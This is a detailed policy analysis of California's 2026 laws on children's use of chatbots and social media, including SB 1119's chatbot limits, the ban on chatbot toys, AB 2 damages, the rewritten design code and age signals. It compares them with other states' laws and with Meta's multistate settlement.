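Suppose a 15-year-old installs a general-purpose chatbot in August 2027. Her phone holds her true age, and no parent links an account. The phone reports that she is between 13 and 15, so all the protections apply.

A user under 18 can chat for an hour before the session ends. The act does not say how long they must wait before starting another, so they may be able to return at once. The operator must stop them after two hours in a day, whatever they used the chatbot for. This limit covers all of one company's chatbots together, but the user can spend another two hours on a different company's chatbot. The operator cannot send notifications urging them to return, and the chatbot cannot draw on what they said a week earlier, apart from the exceptions for safety and preferences.

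She cannot change any of this. Until her parents link an account, they cannot change it either, or block the chatbot through its own controls. If the operator concludes that she is in imminent danger, it has to connect her to a crisis line because it has no linked parent to notify. If it later knows that she has seriously harmed herself in a way the act describes, it must notify a parent if practicable, but it may not have a parent's name or telephone number.

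When a user turns 16, the operator may turn on the chatbot's memory if it has the safeguards. The time limits last until the user turns 18 unless a parent lifts them. The act doesn't specify how to confirm that the adult behind a linked account is really the user's parent, so a willing older friend might be able to pose as one. Entering a false age when first setting up the phone would be an even easier way around the rules.

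### Advertising and data

From July 2027, operators may not show children advertising based on tracking across services, or use personal information about a child to target advertising in a chat. They may still show contextual advertising, chosen using the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses in that session, such as wanting running shoes. They must label these advertisements clearly and may not use this information to build a profile.

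The act also prohibits selling children's personal information gathered through the chatbot. An operator may use or share this information only to provide a service the child asked for, protect safety and security, or meet its legal obligations. The operator may not use dark patterns, meaning designs that impair a user's choices, in the features and controls the act requires.

### Audits

An independent auditor must check each operator's compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the operator first offers a chatbot to the public if that is later. Audits follow every two years, with an extra one before any major change that the operator has assessed as increasing the risk to children. Operators with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. This exemption covers many of the smaller companies that sell chatbots specifically as friends or partners, whose products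 fit the definition best.

The operator sends a summary of the audit to the Attorney General and posts a shorter one on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause and must then keep it confidential. Under the July version of the bill, audits would have been annual, the Attorney General would have received every full report, and qualified researchers would have had access to anonymized audit data. The Attorney General would also have had to publish an annual report. GovBuddy's summary still lists that requirement, but the enacted text does not contain it. The rules on the auditors themselves depend partly on AB 1405, a separate bill.

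### Penalties and lawsuits

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 Californian children could face up to $50 million in penalties. The maximum under AB 1709 for negligence affecting the same number of children is five times as high. Local prosecutors' offices keep the penalties they win, which gives them a reason to bring cases. Only the Attorney General can seek an injunction on the public's behalf.

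Unlike AB 1709, SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue for damages, legal costs and an injunction. They can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, defaults, AI notices and the 14 kinds of output. They cannot sue over violations of the rules on advertising, data, risk assessments or audits, or of the duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

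Legislators narrowed families' right to sue shortly before the vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which drew on reporting by Politico. The July version had also allowed punitive damages, which the enacted text does not mention. SB 243 is more generous in one respect, because anyone injured by a violation of it can claim at least $1,000 per violation, even if their provable loss is smaller. Families keep any rights they have under other laws, so the new act does not block suits like the Raines'.

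### A six-month gap

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to tell the user that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or saying that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) reproduces these rules.

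SB 1119 deletes these rules without setting a later date for the deletion, so they end on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California will have no chatbot rule that requires break reminders for minors or specifically protects them from sexual material. Padilla's SB 300 would have strengthened the old rules, but it went to the inactive file on 30 August and cannot fill the gap.

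SB 243 still requires a suicide and self-harm protocol for users of all ages, a notice where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Laws on obscenity and child abuse material also continue to apply. The age check in SB 1119 has no delayed start, so for half a year an operator must find out which users are children but has very few special duties towards them. Even an operator that chooses to treat every user as a child is not bound by the new protections in January, because the sections that contain them will not yet be in operation.

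The gap looks like a drafting oversight. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, and deleting the old rules removed much of that overlap. The harm depends on the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has its own protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. But a small companion app with no such product could drop its break reminders in January.

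### Support and opposition

OpenAI's support was a change in position. Forlini reports that a year earlier the company opposed regulation by individual states and favoured a national approach. In October 2025 Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, attacked OpenAI for announcing erotica for verified adults less than 24 hours after the industry had "successfully lobbied against" that bill (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Ten months later OpenAI was negotiating with her over SB 1119. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

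In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) backed the act's age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental tools and limits on advertising. It argued that AI is not social media and said that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how many of those teenagers also talk to ChatGPT about their troubles.

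OpenAI defended memory most persistently. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's head of global policy argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognize worrying patterns and support long learning projects. The act accepts only part of this argument. It exempts memory that is necessary for safety at every age, but keeps general memory off for users under 16 unless a parent allows it. OpenAI also wrote in its letter that it looked forward to improving "key provisions" during implementation, so its support may not extend to every detail.

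According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom in the week before the vote, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Legislators narrowed the families' right to sue on the same date that appears on OpenAI's letter. Gizmodo said it was unclear whether Altman had played any part in the changes, and the matching dates don't show whether he did.

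A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the summer version unless legislators amended it, calling its obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final act addresses some of these objections. Audits are due every two years, small operators are exempt from them until 2032, and a company can reuse a similar assessment done under another law. But a startup that admits children must still carry out risk assessments and build parental controls, a crisis protocol and defences against all 14 kinds of output.

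Civil liberties groups were much less hostile to SB 1119 than to AB 1709. Oakland Privacy and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego both offered to support SB 1119 if it were strengthened. EFF's objection to face scans and identity documents under AB 1709 also applies to SB 1119. The device signal addresses this objection for most app users, but not for adults who use a browser and would rather not prove their age to a chatbot they may confide in.

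*A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says the bill will give children who use chatbots the most comprehensive protections in the United States. "Comprehensive" describes the act better than "strictest" because it regulates testing, design, speech, advertising, data and emergencies but lets parents switch off the time limits.

### The moratorium on chatbot toys

SB 867, which Newsom signed on the same day, goes further for toys. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) prohibits anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban begins on 1 January 2027 and ends automatically on 1 January 2031. Parents cannot waive it, but families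 may keep toys they already own.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* describes teddy bears that use the same technology as ordinary chatbots and discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, Padilla also cited toys that told children how to find knives and matches at home. The analysis is of an earlier version, which covered products for children under 18, and the final age limit is lower.

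Children Now, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, while the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867*. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argued in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the approach was too broad, would deny children potentially beneficial technology and would discourage investment. The objection to its breadth has some merit, since the ban makes no exception for toys that pass safety tests. But toy makers can still sell talking toys that fall outside the chatbot definition, such as a doll with a fixed set of replies.

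People injured by a violation can sue on the same terms as under SB 243, for at least $1,000 per violation. The two acts signed that day treat similar technology very differently. From July 2027, a ten-year-old may talk to a companion chatbot on a tablet for two hours a day, or longer if a parent agrees, but shops in California may not sell her a teddy bear that contains the same chatbot.

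## What do the other laws in the package add?

AB 1709 and SB 1119 restrict what companies may offer to children, while AB 2 raises the amount a large social media company owes when its carelessness injures a child. The new design code, AB 2246, covers far more services than the other acts, including games and homework sites. AB 1856 revises the age signal that AB 1709, SB 1119 and the design code use.

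### AB 2 and the price of carelessness

Social media companies were liable for damages if their platforms harmed a child even before AB 2, although CalMatters described the law as making them liable. California's Civil Code makes every person and company responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Ordinary care is the care a reasonable person would take for the safety of others in the same situation. A platform might fail to take ordinary care by releasing a feature that its own research links to self-harm and doing nothing about the risk.

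AB 2 creates no new ground for suing, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Injuries to children* (2026) explains. A family must still prove that the platform was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If it succeeds, the act sets statutory damages at the larger of two sums:

- $5,000 for each violation, up to $1 million per child
- three times the child's actual damages

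Suppose a court finds 300 violations against a child whose provable losses are small. At $5,000 per violation, damages would be $1.5 million, but the platform owes only $1 million because of the cap, which applies to anything above 200 violations. Suppose another child has actual damages of $400,000, mostly for years of treatment. The platform owes three times that amount, or $1.2 million, because the cap limits only per-violation damages. Once actual damages pass about $333,000, tripling them always gives the larger sum.

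The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Injuries to children* (2026), does not define a violation. A violation could mean each harmful feature, each day of use or each video, and the definition could change an award from $5,000 to $1 million. The act also makes its remedies cumulative with those under other laws, so a lawyer for the second child might claim the original $400,000 on top of the $1.2 million. A court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow that.

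The act protects users under 18 and covers only social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. It defines a platform as a service where people can build a profile, list their connections and post things for others to see, so it does not cover an ordinary chatbot. Any waiver of the act is void, including one in a company's terms of service. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2035. It does not apply to cases pending on or before its first day, which excludes the more than 10,000 individual suits against social media companies that were under way in early 2026.

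Families must also pay their own lawyers, since AB 2 does not let the winner recover legal fees. Under SB 1119, the chatbot law, a successful family recovers its legal costs but, unlike under AB 2, only its actual damages.

### Objections to AB 2

TechNet (2026) set out the industry's case in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group also signed. It argued that no company can tell in advance what ordinary care requires, because parents in the same household may disagree about what harms a teenager. The Judiciary Committee answered that platforms already owe this duty, as everyone does. The committee is right about the duty, since carmakers and swimming pool operators must meet the same standard without a list of forbidden designs. TechNet's complaint about the damages is stronger, because "violation" is undefined, which makes the cost of a mistake hard to predict.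 But the letter overstates that cost by describing the maximum as $1 million per violation, when the maximum is per child.

TechNet also predicted that platforms would exclude everyone under 18 or give them a heavily sanitized service, without useful material on drugs, mental health or gender identity. The committee replied that AB 2 imposes no new liability, but this doesn't really answer the objection, because legislators raised the damages to change what companies do, and companies may change in ways legislators did not want. However, TechNet also wrote in its letter that a platform that bans teenagers might still owe damages to one who gets in anyway. A ban would therefore be an unreliable defence, which is a reason to doubt that platforms would exclude everyone under 18.

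TechNet feared that platforms would drop end-to-end encryption to look for abuse. This encryption stops platforms from reading private messages. The act does not mention it, so a court would have to decide whether offering it could ever be careless. TechNet also pointed out in its letter that nothing limits the act to Californian children. Meta and Google have their headquarters in the state, so a Texan can already sue them there. The act leaves open whether a Texan could also claim California's higher damages.

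The legal objections rest on free speech and on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. TechNet argues that a platform's features are inseparable from the posts they display, so Section 230 overrides AB 2. The committee disagreed, relying on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision. Three young men had died in a crash at 113 miles an hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The court allowed two of the families to proceed with their claims because the duty to design a safe product differs from the duties of a publisher.

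A Los Angeles judge followed the same reasoning in the consolidated state suits over addictive design. In the first test trial, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. If AB 2 had applied, it would have tripled the part of the award that compensated actual losses. The committee accepted that a platform's choices about what to show can be protected speech, but argued that this does not excuse careless conduct that injures someone.

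### The rewritten design code

California's first design code, from 2022, never took full effect because courts blocked much of it. The main problem was vague language. Several duties had an exception for practices in the "best interests" of children, and the Ninth Circuit held in March 2026 that companies could not tell what this meant. AB 2246 replaces the old code on 1 January 2027. The table compares the blocked duties, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Online service, product, or feature* (2026) describes them, with AB 2246's final text, which CalMatters reproduces.

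| Subject | 2022 code | 2026 code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A written assessment before each new service, with a review every two years | None |
| Harmful uses of data | No use that the business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being | No direct equivalent; a general duty to take reasonable steps against harm |
| Profiling by default | Only with safeguards, where the service needed it and it served children's best interests | Only with safeguards, where the service needs it or it is necessary to improve the child's safety, privacy or education |
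| Collecting, selling or keeping data | Only what the service needed, unless more served children's best interests | Only what the service needs, or what certain legal purposes require |
| Using data for a new purpose | Only in children's best interests | Only for safety, security, measurement, auditing, system improvement or compliance |
| Dark patterns | None that led children to give extra data, give up privacy or harm their own well-being | None that lead children to give extra data or give up privacy |

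The general duty in the second row is new. It requires a business to take reasonable steps to prevent the four kinds of harm that chatbot makers must assess under SB 1119, including severe psychological harm.

In June, the bill prohibited uses of data that would cause an average child "significant mental suffering or distress". Industry groups objected that the Ninth Circuit had just found similar words too vague in a related context. The final version is narrower because it requires the harm to be severe and foreseeable, but companies may still be unsure what counts as severe.

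Legislators also made concessions on profiling, the use of software to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The June version banned it by default with no exception. Industry groups replied that platforms use personalisation to keep harmful posts away from teenagers. The final text allows profiling that is necessary for safety or for a service the child is "actively and knowingly engaged" with. A video app may well argue that a personalised feed is the service. That argument matters mainly for 16- and 17-year-olds, though the app would still need a parent's consent under SB 976.

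The code covers businesses subject to California's consumer privacy act whose online services children under 18 are likely to use. Signs of this include advertisements aimed at children, a significant number of children in the audience, and features known to attract them, such as cartoons, games or music. The code does not cover internet providers, telephone services or physical products.

Suppose a 12-year-old plays a free puzzle game with cartoon animals. The company must either estimate her age, starting from the device's age signal, or give every player a child's protections. Her privacy settings must start at a high level, and the new code removes the old code's exception for companies that could show a compelling reason for weaker settings. The game may not collect her precise location by default unless a feature strictly needs it, and it must show an obvious sign the whole time it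 is collecting her location. If the game lets her father monitor her activity, it must tell her when he is doing so. The company must write its terms in language she can understand and give her a usable way to report a problem.

The code does not require a company to block any kind of media, and the duty to prevent harm does not require it to monitor users' posts or rank them in a particular way. These limits should help the state defend the code in court, but they also narrow it. A company accused of causing severe psychological harm can respond that a user's post caused the harm and that the company had no duty to look for such posts.

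A more unusual provision lets a child cancel any contract term that the child or a parent accepted "as a result of a design feature" of the service. Minors often have some right to back out of their own contracts, but this provision also covers agreements that a parent made. The quoted phrase is loose enough to cover anything from a purchase prompted by a countdown clock to terms of service accepted by clicking a brightly coloured "agree" button. If it does cover terms of service, a child could perhaps cancel a clause that requires private arbitration and take an AB 2 claim before a jury instead.

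Penalties are twice those of the old code, up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The new code also drops the 90-day period in which a company could avoid liability by correcting a violation. Local prosecutors can now sue, not just the Attorney General. Families cannot sue under the code, and the act bars private suits under any other law based on a breach of it. A family suing under AB 2 must therefore prove carelessness in some other way.

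### The age signal stays with apps

AB 1856 is the package's law on age assurance. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and it is chapter 184 of the year's statutes. According to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), the May version would have created a parallel signal for browsers and for websites that other laws require to check ages. Legislators removed that part in the summer. It is absent from the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), so the 2025 act still has a gap for browsers.

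The law partly closes this gap. Once an app's developer has received a signal, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range on its website too, if the user can open an account there for the same service. A 14-year-old who has Instagram on her phone therefore still counts as a minor when she logs in through a browser. If she has never installed the app, the platform receives no signal and must use the fallback age check under SB 976.

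The other changes mostly concern wrong or missing signals:

- A developer with "clear and convincing" information of its own about a user's age must rely on that information instead of the signal. An example is a parent who has set up a child's profile within a family account.
- No company subject to the act may prompt users to change the age they have entered.
- Nobody may request a signal unless a law requires it, and those who receive one may not pass it on for other purposes.
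- Companies that try in good faith to comply are not liable for an erroneous signal. Nor does the act make anyone liable when a person borrows a device whose signal describes somebody else.
- Operating systems that anyone may copy, change and redistribute, such as most versions of Linux, are exempt.

The first change weakens a defence that platforms could otherwise have used easily under AB 1709. A platform that receives a signal that a 12-year-old is an adult cannot rely on it if the platform's own records clearly show her age, but it does not have to search for such records.

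The rules begin on 1 January 2027, but for devices set up before that date, operating system makers have until 1 July to ask for the user's age. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for most apps already on a device. The ban on addictive feeds has no such grace period. For up to six months, therefore, platforms may receive no signal from many of the phones now in use and will have to use the SB 976 check, which may involve a face scan or an identity document.

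EFF (2026) dropped its opposition once the browser mandate was gone and open-source systems were exempt. It still considers the 2025 act unconstitutional and expects fines of up to $7,500 per affected child to push companies into checking documents, which the act does not require. The protection for good-faith mistakes makes that less likely for Apple or Google, which can pass on the age an account holder enters.

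### Abuse material and schools

The package also covers child abuse material, including AI-generated material. Neither CalMatters nor Xinhua says what a company must do when it receives a report of abuse. Under the general rule, these provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 1128 lets families opt out of take-home school devices, but only in kindergarten and the transitional year before it. The Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes the opt-out more broadly, saying that the laws let families opt out of school laptops.

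AB 1159 updates the state's privacy laws for educational technology and extends their protections to higher education from July 2027, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026). Many of the students who benefit will be adults, so it is an odd fit in a package on children. The two digital literacy laws, AB 2071 and AB 2298, cover what pupils learn about technology and place no limits on the platforms.

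### Who may audit a chatbot

SB 1119 ties part of its rules on auditors to another bill, AB 1405, which is probably one of the two auditor laws that Newsom signed earlier that week. CalMatters does not give the two laws' bill numbers.

Such standards matter because SB 1119 leaves each chatbot company to obtain its own audit, and a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Rules on who may audit, and how, could limit that choice. They do not change SB 1119's audit timetable or its exemption for smaller companies.

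## How do other states restrict young people's use of social media?

By July 2026, 21 states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, according to *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown. Legislators introduced nearly 300 bills on children's online safety that year, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. States use five main methods: bans on accounts below a certain age, parental consent for accounts, limits on features or hours, design codes, and age checks by app stores. California's AB 1709 uses limits on features, banning addictive feeds and autoplay.

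Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that no state had put into effect a full ban like Australia's, which bars everyone under 16 from holding an account on the major platforms. But several states have laws tougher than AB 1709 on at least one point.

| Law | Ages | Main rule | Can a parent allow it? | Age check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | No addictive feed or autoplay | No | Device's age signal, then a fallback check | Starts 1 January 2027 |
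| Florida HB 3 | Under 14 | No account | No | Platform chooses the method | Enforceable; lawsuit continues |
| Florida HB 3 | 14 and 15 | No account without consent | Yes | Platform chooses the method | Enforceable; lawsuit continues |
| Georgia SB 351 | Under 16 | No account without consent | Yes | Platform must verify age | Appeals court lifted the injunction in October 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 1891 | Under 18 | No account without consent | Yes | Platform must verify age | No injunction as of July 2026; lawsuit continues |
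| Minnesota HF 4138 | Under 16 | No account without consent; no infinite scroll, autoplay or push notifications | The account, yes | Platform must verify age | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| Virginia SB 854 | Under 16 | One hour a day on each app | Yes | A user's stated age can be enough | At least partly blocked as of July 2026 |
| Texas app-store law | Under 18 | No app download without consent | Yes | App store must verify age | In force during an appeal |
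| Utah app-store law | Under 18 | No app download without consent | Yes | App store must verify age | Mostly starts 6 May 2027 |

### Florida's ban on accounts

Florida's HB 3, signed in 2024, bars children under 14 from having social media accounts, even with a parent's consent. Children aged 14 and 15 may have an account if a parent agrees.

Whether Florida or California is stricter depends on the child's age and on the parents. Florida bars 13-year-olds from having accounts, which is clearly stricter than California's rule allowing them accounts without addictive features. But Florida's ban raises the minimum age by only about a year, since most large platforms already refuse users under 13. They do so because a federal privacy law requires parental consent before they collect younger children's data.

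Once a child turns 14, a parent in Florida can sign them up for the ordinary version of Instagram, with its personalised feed, but a parent in California cannot do so until the child turns 16. However, a 15-year-old in Florida needs a parent's permission to open an account, while a 15-year-old in California does not.

DeSantis had vetoed an earlier bill that barred everyone under 16 and gave parents no say, according to The Verge Today. Florida, like California, therefore considered rules close to Australia's but adopted weaker ones. Massachusetts may go further. Tech Policy Press reported that a proposal there to restrict all users under 14 was advancing rapidly.

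HB 3 also covers fewer companies than AB 1709. According to the Associated Press' *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (White, 2026), HB 3 applies only to platforms that induce children to use them heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one of several addictive features. AB 1709 has no test of how much children use a service. Florida's age check for social media is also not especially strict. The law requires pornographic sites to make sure users are adults, but it lets social media platforms decide how to find users who are too young.

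Florida can now enforce its law barring young children from social media. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued to block it with the backing of Meta, TikTok and Snap, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). A federal judge granted an injunction in 2025, but the Eleventh Circuit appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case. On 14 October 2026, three of the court's judges unanimously overturned the injunction. They thought the law would probably survive a full challenge because it does not depend on what posts say and burdens little more speech than it needs to. The case now returns to the trial court in Tallahassee, where Florida could still lose.

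### Parental consent for accounts

Many states let parents decide whether a child can have an account. Georgia requires parental consent until a child turns 16, and Tennessee until 18. California requires no consent for an account at any age. A 17-year-old there needs a parent's permission only for a personalised feed, under SB 976, the 2024 law on addictive feeds.

Consent laws restrict which children can use a platform, while AB 1709 regulates what they encounter there. Tennessee's law is much stricter than California's for a teenager whose parents are reluctant to consent. But a law that only requires consent changes almost nothing for a teenager whose parents approve every request without much thought, because the teenager then gets the same feed as an adult. Consent laws also need a stricter age check than California's signal, since a platform has to know which users are children before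 it can ask for a parent's consent.

In July, Mayer Brown listed Georgia's law as at least partly blocked. On 15 October, the day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the Georgia injunction too, finding that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

Lists of enforceable laws can be misleading, as Ohio's law requiring consent for users under 16 shows. On 18 June a panel of the Sixth Circuit threw out a permanent injunction against the law, and Mayer Brown then listed Ohio among the states with no injunction in effect. But NetChoice asked the full court to reconsider, and in August the court said that Ohio could not yet enforce the law, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026). MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social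 Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reported that an appeals court revived NetChoice's effort to block Tennessee's law later that month. That ruling gave NetChoice another chance to seek an injunction but did not grant one.

Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but Mayer Brown reported that month that a court had blocked part of it. No injunction was blocking Mississippi's consent law, though its appeal was still under way.

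### Limits on features and hours

Minnesota's HF 4138, which Governor Tim Walz signed on 26 May 2026, is the closest counterpart to AB 1709. According to *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children* (Griffith, 2026), children under 16 need a parent's consent to open an account, and their accounts start with the highest privacy settings. The law also bans infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications on children's accounts.

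AB 1709 bans only one of those features, autoplay, unless the Attorney General adds the others. Minnesota also has a consent rule that California lacks. California goes further by banning personalised feeds, which are not among the features Griffith names. Under Minnesota's law, a 15-year-old would have to stop and load more posts, but the platform might still choose them from her viewing history. In California, she could scroll without end, but the platform would have to choose the posts in some other way.

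It is unclear whether California's or Minnesota's law would do more to reduce the time children spend on an app. California's AB 1709 targets the selection of posts, which is harder for a platform to replace than endless scrolling, so it may cost companies more. But Minnesota's law contains more restrictions, and California's claim to the strictest rule on features is much weaker than press coverage suggests.

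Idaho's Stop Harms from Addictive Social Media Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as AB 1709. Zeale reports that it requires parental consent for minors and restricts certain design features. Users aged 16 and younger must have the strictest privacy settings, which only a parent can relax. Platforms may not show minors paid advertisements, a rule AB 1709 lacks. Idaho's law covers only platforms with more than $1 billion in annual advertising revenue, while AB 1709 has no revenue threshold. A small video app popular with schoolchildren could therefore fall under AB 1709 but not Idaho's law.

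New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 resembles SB 976 more than AB 1709, because it lets a parent consent to an addictive feed for a child under 18. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by privacy lawyers, the state also passed a law in 2026 that sets the wording of mental health warnings on platforms with certain feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll. These warnings do not remove the features. California has its own warning label law, AB 56, which starts in January 2027.

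Virginia instead limits time, with a default of one hour a day on each social media app for users under 16 (Washington Examiner, *Virginia to crack down on youth social media and classroom cellphone use*, 2025). Because the limit applies to each app separately, a child with five apps may spend five hours a day on them. California's AB 1709 has no time limit, although SB 976 has an hour-a-day default for minors' addictive feeds. Under Virginia's law, a parent can raise the limit, and a platform can rely on a neutral age screen, which asks for a date of birth without hinting at which answer unlocks the service, though a child who knows what the question is for can lie. Mayer Brown listed the law as at least partly blocked in July.

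### Design codes

Five states had separate design codes by July 2026: California, Maryland, Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina. Connecticut, Colorado and Montana had put comparable duties into their general privacy laws. New Jersey adopted a separate code on 11 August, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the New Jersey Kids Code Act.

South Carolina's code, in force since February 2026, is the first of its kind to require an independent audit every year, with reports that go to the state's Attorney General and that the public can read, according to Inside Privacy. California's new code, AB 2246, requires no audit, so a parent in South Carolina should be able to learn more about a platform's compliance than a parent in California, if the auditors do their work well.

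New Jersey's law sets minors' accounts to the strictest privacy settings by default and limits how often or how far platforms can press minors to change them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The limit matters because repeated prompts could lead children to turn off the protective defaults. AB 1709 has no such limit for addictive features. New Jersey's restrictions start in September 2027, eight months after California's code.

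### Age checks by app stores

Alabama has joined Texas, Utah and Louisiana in requiring app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The store must use a commercially reasonable method to check a customer's age. These four states' age checks are much stricter than California's, which relies on the age that someone typed into a device.

App-store laws do less about what happens after the download. Texas's law, for example, does not change the TikTok feed once a parent approves the app. A teenager who cannot download an app may also still be able to open the same platform in a browser. California's age signal has a similar gap.

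The Texas law is the only one of the four in force. A lower court had blocked it, but the Fifth Circuit lifted the block on 4 June 2026. On 6 July, the Supreme Court refused to step in while the appeal continued. Alabama's law starts on 1 January 2027 and Louisiana's on 1 July 2027.

Utah's legislature removed the state's own power to enforce its law while CCIA was asking a court to block it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). Only private individuals can now sue under it. People who challenge a law before it takes effect normally sue the official who would enforce it, so the change left CCIA with little to ask the court for, and the two sides agreed to end the case. The same amendment delayed most of the law until 6 May 2027 and extended its age checks to existing accounts.

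Other states are also following California's milder model, in which a parent supplies the child's age but does not have to approve each app. From July 2028, Colorado will require operating systems to ask for a user's age and send apps an age signal. They will have until January 2029 to ask the owners of older devices. Illinois has similar requirements.

### Penalties and lawsuits

A law's maximum penalty matters less if only a busy public prosecutor can seek it, so the next table shows both the maximum public penalty and whether families can sue.

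| Law | Maximum public penalty | Can a family sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1709 | $50,000 per child | No |
| California AB 2 | None | Yes, for up to $1 million per child or three times actual damages, whichever is larger |
| Florida HB 3 | $50,000 per violation | Yes, for up to $10,000 |
| Virginia SB 854 | $7,500 per violation | No |
| Utah app-store law | None | Yes |

Florida's top penalty is the same as AB 1709's, but Florida also allows private claims, which AB 1709 does not. A Florida child who held an account unlawfully can claim a small sum without showing the kind of injury that AB 2 requires. AB 2 offers far more to a child who has been seriously harmed, and California's laws provide for the largest sums of any in this table.

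A family's case is harder to win under California's AB 2 than under the rule Utah adopted in 2023. AB 2 leaves the burden of proof with the family, and causation is usually the hardest part of a mental health claim. Utah reversed that burden. The Utah House of Representatives' *Utah Leads the Nation on Social Media and Child Safety* describes a "rebuttable presumption", an assumption in the family's favour that stands unless the company disproves it. Under such a presumption, gaps in the science count against the company instead of the family.

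Utah's lead here is uncertain, however. Its legislature rewrote the 2023 laws a year later. In July 2026, Mayer Brown still listed SB 194, part of that rewrite, as at least partly blocked. AB 2 has not been rewritten or blocked.

### The Meta settlement

A settlement has already removed much of the difference between states for Facebook and Instagram. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and Florida and New Mexico did not join.

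A federal judge in Oakland signed the consent judgment the same day (PPC Land, 2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. Meta has six months from that date, until late February 2027, to change its products, and most of the changes must stay in place for at least ten years.

The table compares California's social media statutes with the main settlement terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

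| Subject | Meta settlement, users under 18 | California statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | Users can choose a feed without it | Banned under 16; needs a parent's consent at 16 and 17 |
| Daily time | Two hours across both apps unless a parent lifts the limit | No overall limit in AB 1709 |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block | No block on access in AB 1709 |
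| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | SB 976 sets shorter hours, but courts have blocked parts of that act |
| Like counts | Hidden | The Ninth Circuit held SB 976's rule unconstitutional |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | Banned | No specific rule in AB 1709 |
| Outside checks | Independent auditor | No audit under AB 1709 |

The Attorney General describes the agreement as banning like counts, while PPC Land says they are hidden by default, which would let teenagers switch them back on. Either way, the states got Meta to agree to a restriction that the Ninth Circuit would not let California impose by statute.

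Meta must also detect users under 18, remove children under 13, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The time limit and night block also apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, whom AB 1709 does not cover. For them, the settlement changes more on Instagram than any law Newsom signed in September.

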